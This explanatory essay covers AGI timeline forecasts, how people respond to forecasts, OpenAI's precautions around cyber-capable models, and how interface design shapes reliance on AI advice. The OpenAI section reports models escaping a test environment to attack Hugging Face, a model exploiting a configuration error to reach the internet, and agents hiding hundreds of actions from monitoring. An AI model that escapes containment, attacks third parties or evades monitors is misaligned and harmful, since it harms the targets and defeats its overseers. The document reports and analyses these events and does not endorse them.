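The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must be on sale and must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

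The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave it an 80% chance, but expects it slightly earlier, by 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast, because the date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by the remaining 80% lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and by 2065 from 75% to about 60%, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but someone who plans around 2050 could be wrong by most of a decade.

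In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast a much earlier date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that he said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". His forecast sets no limit on running costs and doesn't require the AI to be on sale or a panel to agree that it exists. It also gives no probability, so "most likely" could mean a chance above 50% or only that no other two-year period was likelier. These differences explain part of the gap of more than twenty years, but probably not all of it.

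Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Their answers depend heavily on the question's wording and can change quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

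Shorter-range forecasts offer some evidence about the panel's accuracy. The institute asked for the length of the longest software task that an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts were probably too cautious about this benchmark, but that is little evidence of whether 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI.

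With forecasts this far apart, a person can sensibly plan for a date she thinks is unlikely. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that most people working on AI risk should focus on early arrival, partly because their work would make more difference. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Suppose also that a year's work aimed at early arrival would achieve six times as much if AGI came early as a year's work aimed at late arrival would if AGI came late. Preparing for early arrival is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and preparing for late arrival 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But the sixfold advantage is at least as hard to estimate as the date, and if it were only threefold, preparing for early arrival would be worth 0.6 and preparing for late arrival would be better.

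### Telling people that AI will take jobs soon

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 American adults responded to different forecast dates. In March 2024, three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income and retraining.

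Together, the three forecasts modestly raised worry about unemployment but did not change policy views. Closer dates generally did not worry people more than distant ones. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that people barely changed their views about when job losses would occur, and that only the 2060 forecast produced a statistically significant increase in worry by itself. This doesn't establish that 2060 is more alarming than 2026, because one group's result can be statistically significant while another's narrowly misses, even if the two hardly differ.

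Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Participants who dismissed the 2026 forecast had little reason to change their plans. But some may have ignored it because they already expected AGI in 2026. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reported that the median forecast for AGI was only two years away. If people already expected AGI that soon, however, the 2060 forecast should have reassured them, and it did not.

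Discounting, or caring less about distant events, can't explain the result by itself, because it would make the 2026 forecast the most worrying. But greater disbelief in the 2026 forecast could have offset it. Suppose people give the 2026 forecast a 20% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 60% chance, but care only a third as much about losing work in 2060. Both forecasts would then worry them equally. Testing this would require measuring how credible people found each date, which Menon and Zhang did not do.

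People may also worry without seeing anything useful to do. This could explain why someone would not prepare for a job loss, but it explains unchanged policy views less well, since supporting a basic income in a survey takes little effort. Respondents might still have doubted that any of the policies would work. They may also have found little to support in politics, as Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

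People can reasonably keep their policy views after seeing a new forecast. By the cost-loss rule, a forecast should change a decision only if it moves the probability across the person's threshold for acting. Someone who supported retraining at a 30% risk of mass unemployment has no reason to change her mind at 50%, and neither does someone who would support it only above 80%.

### Before and after a talk on AI risk

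An evening of argument might change people's views more than a short text. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed objections with Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, audience members each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

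Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean answer, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges they chose, rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. People who said they had previously heard little about the subject changed their answers most.

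| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense if newcomers heard arguments that the others already knew. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or sitting in a sympathetic audience. Anonymous voting would have reduced the pressure to agree with the speaker, but not removed it. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when a persuasive talk might have made people feel they had known less beforehand. The expert row reflects two people who changed their answers.

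The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, its estimate was much higher than the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Harvard question assumed unimpeded development and the survey question did not. Someone who expects governments to intervene could consistently answer 70% at Harvard and give a much lower probability without that assumption.

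Kestin and Soares treat the audience's increased confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive argument can raise confidence whether or not it is right, much as receiving ChatGPT's flawed plans made people more confident in themselves. The only evidence that people might act differently is that the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and agreeing with that doesn't commit anyone to act.

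### Why training choices are hard to interpret

People's decisions about whether to learn a new skill would be better evidence of how they act on a forecast. Two registered trials look relevant, but their registry entries give no results. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett and three other investigators, 2026) is a trial of how beliefs about technological progress affect learning decisions. Its entry withholds the design and outcomes so that participants can't learn them, and gives an end date of 30 September 2026. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos and then ask whether they wanted to opt in to upskilling. The videos explained how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic idea. That trial therefore tests how people respond to explanations of AI's effects instead of forecasts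 of when it will arrive.

Even if a trial of timelines produced results, they could be hard to interpret, because the same forecast can give people reasons to act in opposite ways. Suppose a course costs $2,000 and raises income by $1,000 a year until AI takes over the skill. The course is worth taking if AI won't take over for more than two years. A forecast that it will happen in one year should put people off this course, but might encourage them to take another on supervising AI. If equal numbers respond in each way, total enrolment won't change. Similarly, the farmers in Telangana seemed hardly to respond until researchers separated good news from bad. Researchers would need to ask participants what they expect before showing them the forecast, and record which course they choose.

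### How OpenAI acted before it was sure

AI companies also have to act on uncertain findings about what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels that trigger precautions. If a model reaches "High" in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

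OpenAI has applied its High safeguards before establishing that a model had reached that level. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent with High safeguards for biology and chemistry, although the system card reported no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. In December, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on security challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

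On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

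OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

In July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. It is therefore unclear how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the Astra tests alone.

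On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system. The threshold's definition requires success against "many" systems or a new kind of end-to-end attack. The announcement gives detailed examples from only a few kinds of software, so the designation still involved some judgement.

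### Why a small chance can justify a precaution

A company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous will act only when the chance of harm is close to 100%. That makes sense only if the precaution costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. Suppose a training run costs 100, and monitoring adds 20 but would prevent a breach that costs 2,000. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 1%. If abandoning the run would cost 400, it would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 20%.

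The relevant probability is the chance of harm, which is lower than the chance that the model can cause it. If Astra had a 30% chance of being at the Critical level, and a model at that level had a 10% chance of causing a breach without monitoring, the chance of such a breach would be 3%. In this example, that risk would justify monitoring but not abandoning the run. OpenAI similarly monitored all agentic use of Astra but stopped only the work that did not meet its controls. A temporary pause also allows time for more tests, and OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about Astra within 25 days.

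These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published neither a probability nor an estimate of the loss. Outsiders can't check its threshold, because "cannot rule out" is true whether the probability is 1% or 90%. They also can't score the statement afterward, because it would still have been true if Astra had turned out to be harmless. If OpenAI attached probabilities to such findings, outsiders could eventually check whether those probabilities were calibrated. As with any low threshold, the precautions could be worthwhile even if most of them proved unnecessary.

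### Objections to leaving the decision to the company

OpenAI would not bear the whole cost of an attack by one of its models. If monitoring costs 20 and a breach costs 2,000, of which the company bears only 200, it saves money by monitoring only when the chance of a breach is above 10%. When everyone's losses are counted, monitoring is worthwhile above 1%. The company also decides for itself whether a model is dangerous. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

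Accounts differ on how independently OpenAI's staff can assess catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing them. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and other areas all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, different senior staff are responsible for different risks. This could bring in more expertise, or it could make it harder for anyone to see the combined risk.

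A low threshold also fails if the company underestimates a model's abilities and wrongly places it below the threshold. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that AI companies make, including testing models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities. The attack shows how important that commitment is, and it is a stronger objection to OpenAI's approach than any unnecessary pause would be.

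Precautions can also harm people who would have used the model well. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Defenders without access would have to use weaker tools to look for flaws. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, to a few vetted customers. It said its researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Delaying access to such a model delays repairs to software as well as attacks on it.

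OpenAI's stricter controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

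## How interface design changes reliance

People who build AI tools choose what to show beside the AI's answer, when to show that answer, and whether to show one at all. These choices can change how often users follow the AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose users disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 75 of them. One design makes users accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. They gain 7.5 right answers and lose 2.5, a net gain of 5, so the design looks helpful. If the AI were right on only 25 of the questions, the same design would make them lose a net 5 right answers. A second design makes users accept 10 points more of the AI's right answers and 10 points fewer of its wrong ones, which gains them 10 right answers in both cases.

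### Showing how confident the AI is

An interface can simply add the probability that the AI's answer is right, so that users can look harder at doubtful cases. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 445 people. Participants read descriptions of individuals and made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group had no AI, a second saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and its uncertainty for that case.

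Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy considerably, and seeing the uncertainty raised it a little more, though the second gain only just reached statistical significance. People's own confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right, and they took no longer to answer. However, the researchers used the correct answers to make the uncertainty track the model's mistakes. A designer can't do that for new cases, so these results are close to a best case.

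An experiment with a real image-recognition model found a similar gain. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with the model's ranking of six possible labels. About half of them also saw a probability for each label. They got 57% right, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. Average confidence was about the same in both groups (58% and 56%), so the probabilities brought accuracy closer to confidence. But always choosing the model's first label would have scored 59%, so the probabilities may have helped mainly by leading people to follow the model more often.

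Other experiments found that uncertainty displays changed reliance without improving accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Three groups saw the model's uncertainty in different forms:

| What people saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty display |
|---|---|
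| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement with the AI |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | The same, and less checking of outside sources |
| Shading on individual words the model was unsure of | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably raised accuracy. The shading was based on the probability the model assigned to each word, which can be low because several words would fit equally well, and high in the middle of a false claim. Readers may also have assumed that someone had checked a mostly unshaded answer.

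In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked 190 people to estimate apartment rents with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. People who saw a curve gave estimates closer to the prediction whatever the curve's width or shape, even when it had two peaks and the predicted rent lay in the unlikely gap between them. Gaertig and Simmons likewise found that ranges made advice more persuasive regardless of its quality. But McGrath and colleagues describe a later study of hospital-bed forecasts in which more prominent displays of uncertainty made people less willing to follow the model.

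The quality of the uncertainty estimate may explain part of this disagreement. Kim and colleagues' results on random hedges implied that expressing doubt helps users of a good model only if the doubt falls mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the placement of doubt directly by showing 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, and asking them whether the AI had picked the right one. People who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

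The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to messages about moves they knew were wrong. People accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. In another group, the model's own uncertainty determined which messages expressed doubt. That uncertainty barely separated wrong moves from right ones, with an AUC of about 0.55. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

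### Why the user needs different strengths from the AI

Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not improve a user's answers. Suppose an AI gives 90% confidence on 50 cases and 60% on another 50, and is right at exactly those rates. A user who always follows it gets 75 answers right. The obvious way to use these confidence levels is to accept the AI's answer at 90% and decide alone at 60%, but that improves the total only if the user is right on more than 60% of the cases they decide alone.

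| | User's accuracy on the AI's 90% cases | User's accuracy on the AI's 60% cases | Right answers if she always follows the AI | Right answers if she decides alone at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 80% | 75 | 85 |
| Beth | 80% | 50% | 75 | 70 |

Ana benefits from the warning because she does well on the cases where the AI does poorly. Beth does even worse than the AI on those cases, so the warning leads her to replace its answers with worse ones. She would do best to follow the AI every time, and she doesn't need to see its confidence to do that.

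Beth's problem arose in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues summarise. Confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as intended, but did not improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. In Marusich and colleagues' experiments, participants had the same information as the AI, so they had few ways to improve on it. In the first experiment, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions.

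A weak user can still benefit from seeing the AI's confidence when she can do more than choose an answer. Beth can't improve on a 60% diagnosis herself, but she can order a test or ask a colleague. She might also need the probability to apply the cost-loss rule. An experiment that only counts right answers wouldn't measure either benefit.

### Percentages, frequencies, dots and colours

A display can show a 30% risk as a percentage or as a frequency, such as "3 in 10 patients like this one". The frequency makes clear what the 30% is a share of, which many readers of rain forecasts get wrong. There is little evidence that frequencies improve decisions made with AI. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) report in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* that in a 2024 experiment on skin-cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, frequencies helped people adjust their reliance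 on the AI. But Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, cite what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that the advantage over percentages is still uncertain.

A *quantile dot plot* shows possible outcomes as dots that people can count. If a bus might come at any time between 8:00 and 8:15, the plot could place 20 dots across those 15 minutes, each standing for a 5% chance. If three dots fall before 8:04, a passenger who arrives at 8:04 has a 15% chance of having missed the bus. McGrath and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used different displays to decide when to leave for a bus. Participants improved with practice whichever display they used, but performed most consistently with dot plots.

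Marusich and colleagues found no such advantage. In their second experiment, 600 people saw the AI's uncertainty as either dots or a needle on a dial, and as either a single probability or a spread of probabilities. The four groups were about equally accurate. The results may differ because a passenger needs the whole spread of arrival times to decide when to leave, while someone predicting whether a student will pass needs only one probability.

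Professionals can misread ranges too. Rollwagen and colleagues built a scheduling tool that forecast how many nurses a hospital ward would need, with a range meant to contain the true number 95% of the time. Nurses and shift planners who tried the tool often misunderstood the range, and seeing it made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence would be reasonable if they had been too sure before, but a planner who misreads the range could easily schedule too many or too few nurses.

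Colours seem easier to read than ranges, but they hide differences within each colour and exaggerate differences between them. Markus and colleagues had 104 people answer customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. Half saw a decimal score beside each reply and half saw a traffic light. Overall, neither format won and both took about the same effort, but they had opposite effects on two emails for which the AI ranked the right reply second:

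| Score of the AI's first choice (wrong) | Score of its second choice (right) | Colours shown | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | yellow, red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 | 0.43 | yellow, yellow | 66% | 88% |

On the first email, the red light seems to have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. On the second, two yellow lights made the replies look equally good and left people to decide, while the decimals made the wrong reply look better. This explanation is tentative because there were only two emails, and they also differed in difficulty. Both emails would have shown two yellow lights if the boundary between red and yellow had been moved to 0.20.

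### Prediction sets

An AI can also show a *prediction set*, a list of answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate. The usual method is *conformal prediction*. Suppose a designer wants lists that include the right animal for 90% of photographs. She runs the model on 1,000 photographs that people have already identified and records the probability it gave to the correct animal each time. If that probability was at least 8% for 900 of them, the system lists every animal that gets at least 8% for each new photograph.

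| | Wolf | Husky | Coyote | Fox | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% | wolf |
| Photograph 2 | 45% | 32% | 18% | 5% | wolf, husky, coyote |

If new photographs resemble the old ones, the model's list of possible animals will include the right one about 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Users can see how uncertain the model is from the length of the list, and can use their own knowledge to choose from this smaller set of options.

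*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists with 450 people on three tasks. Some people saw no list, some saw lists of a fixed length, and others saw conformal lists, which varied in length. The fixed and conformal lists contained the right answer equally often, but people were moderately more accurate with the conformal ones on all three tasks. The conformal lists were also shorter on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether people used length as a sign of uncertainty or just had fewer wrong answers to choose from. People answered fastest with conformal lists on two tasks. On the third, labelling emotions, they were fastest with no list, perhaps because reading the list took more time than it saved.

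The 90% rate is an average, so it can hide poor performance on hard cases, just as an AI's overall accuracy can. The list may also leave out something the user needs to act on. For example, a list of diagnoses with a cutoff of 8% would omit a dangerous illness with a 5% chance, even if a doctor should treat that illness when its chance is as low as 1%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes more generally that research on these lists prioritizes how often they contain the truth over how good the resulting decisions are, and that researchers still understand little about how people use them.

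### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* designs slow people down so that they think for themselves. The system might ask for the user's answer first, delay the AI's answer, or require the user to give a reason the AI could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. It describes an earlier experiment in which asking people to consider why an AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did.

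People often disliked the designs that worked best, finding them frustrating or cumbersome. Markus and colleagues also report that forcing took more mental effort. Outside the laboratory, people can click through a screen they resent or stop using the tool.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People who are given time to check an answer may still not know enough to find a mistake. A delay alone might even make an AI's answer seem more thoughtful, as moderate delays did in the study of chatbot replies.

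Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's creates a commitment, which can lead them to keep that answer whether it is right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if their confidence in their own was lowest, and 36% of the time if it was highest. This would be sensible if confidence were a good guide to accuracy, but for many people it is not.

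The extra effort also takes time. Suppose a tool adds a 30-second pause to each of 100 decisions, and the AI is wrong in 10 of them. The pause helps users catch three more mistakes but also leads them to reject one more right answer. Users therefore get two more decisions right for 50 minutes of pauses, or 25 minutes each. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision wastes an hour, but not if it wastes ten minutes. Pausing only on the 20 decisions where the AI is least confident would reduce the total to 10 minutes, but wouldn't help users catch mistakes the AI makes confidently.

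### Why explanations often fail, and when they work

Explanations often make an AI's wrong answers more convincing as well as its right ones, even though they are meant to let users judge whether the AI's reasoning supports its answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

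Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students an AI's answer to each puzzle first and then its explanation, to measure the effect of each. The students solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. The explanation barely changed their accuracy, at 49%, but it raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, following it more often was enough to raise accuracy. The same increase in reliance could have lowered accuracy if the AI had been worse.

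Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They followed its overall advice more when these two conclusions agreed, but did not follow it less when the conclusions disagreed. The researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was equally accurate whether or not its conclusions agreed, so agreement was not evidence that its advice was right. Participants could hardly have known this, and agreement does indicate accuracy in many systems. Their greater reliance when the conclusions agreed is therefore easier to defend than their failure to rely less on the advice when the conclusions disagreed.

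*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition because people can see whether the line crosses a wall, whereas a paragraph asserting that an apartment's location justifies its rent does not.

Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether it comes with an explanation. Showing people evidence they can evaluate may therefore help more than describing the AI's reasoning.

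Cohen and colleagues' other two experiments suggest why studies of explanations and confidence displays disagree. In one, 100 students had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. In each experiment, the AI was right on six of the ten questions, so students who always copied it would score 60%.

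| Task and help provided | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 76% | 38% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and AI-written explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Logic: answer only | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 55.5% |
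| Logic: answer and AI-written explanation | 89% | 48% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, students were right 25% of the time alone and much more often when they saw the AI's answer. None of the extra information shown with the answer made a statistically significant difference. On the logic questions, AI-written explanations clearly beat every other kind of help. With them, students accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

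A student can check a written argument directly against a written logic question and may spot a bad step. To check a written explanation of a visual pattern, she has to turn the words back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. The model's probabilities also gave students more warning of possible errors on the visual puzzles, where it often spread them over several answers. On the logic questions, it often gave nearly all the probability to a wrong answer.

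These reasons are plausible, but the experiments can't separate them because the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed. Only 20 students received each kind of help, so the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit on the visual puzzles. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

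A designer can have the AI stay silent when it is unsure, which is called *abstention*. An AI that answered only its 90% cases would work well for Ana, who would give 85 right answers. Beth would give 70, compared with 75 if the AI always answered and she always followed it. Abstention prevents users from following the AI's less certain answers, which they could still do if the AI showed those answers with a low confidence score.

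Withholding an AI's advice on some decisions may also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first and could change their answers after seeing the AI's advice. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when its input seemed useful, and it gave none on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then compared the groups on the last two decisions, where both got advice.

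| Share who switched to the AI's choice | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly (115) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

The AI's silence made self-rated experts more willing to take its advice later, perhaps because they had spent less effort comparing its advice with their own judgment. Everyone else became slightly less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The difference in how the two groups responded to the silence was statistically significant.

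Part of the effect may come from unnecessary advice given to the other group. When the AI stayed silent for one group, it told the other to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked an equally good one. A few such pointless corrections could annoy a confident person. The experiment is also weak evidence about over-reliance, because the AI's advice was always sound and its silences were random. In real use, an AI that stays silent when it is unsure would also withhold some bad advice, and users would learn from its silence that a case was difficult.

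A system can also decide case by case whether to use the AI's answer or the person's. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a system had used the AI's answer whenever its top probability exceeded the second by a large enough margin, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. All of the gain would have come from using more of the AI's right answers (95% instead of 76%), since the share of its wrong answers that were corrected would have fallen from 38% to 31%. Nobody used this system, and the calculation reused 20 students' answers to ten puzzles, so the same rule might do worse on new puzzles.

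## What users learn from outcomes and from training

The rule for choosing between the AI's answers and the students' used a record of when each had been right. Someone who uses an AI regularly builds up a similar record if she finds out whether its answers were right. If the AI is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, she could learn to treat its 90% as 60%.

### Learning what a stated confidence is worth

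Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can make this correction. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately, and repeated this for 50 trials in total. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

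The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each of four groups. In one group, the AI was usually right when its confidence was low and wrong when it was high.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
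| Too low | accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to use the AI's confidence just as well when it was too high or too low as when it was standard. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that describes each person by two numbers. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far the person trusts the AI whatever confidence it states, and sensitivity, *w*, is how much the stated confidence matters to them. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the person thinks it has a chance *v* of being right, where

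log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

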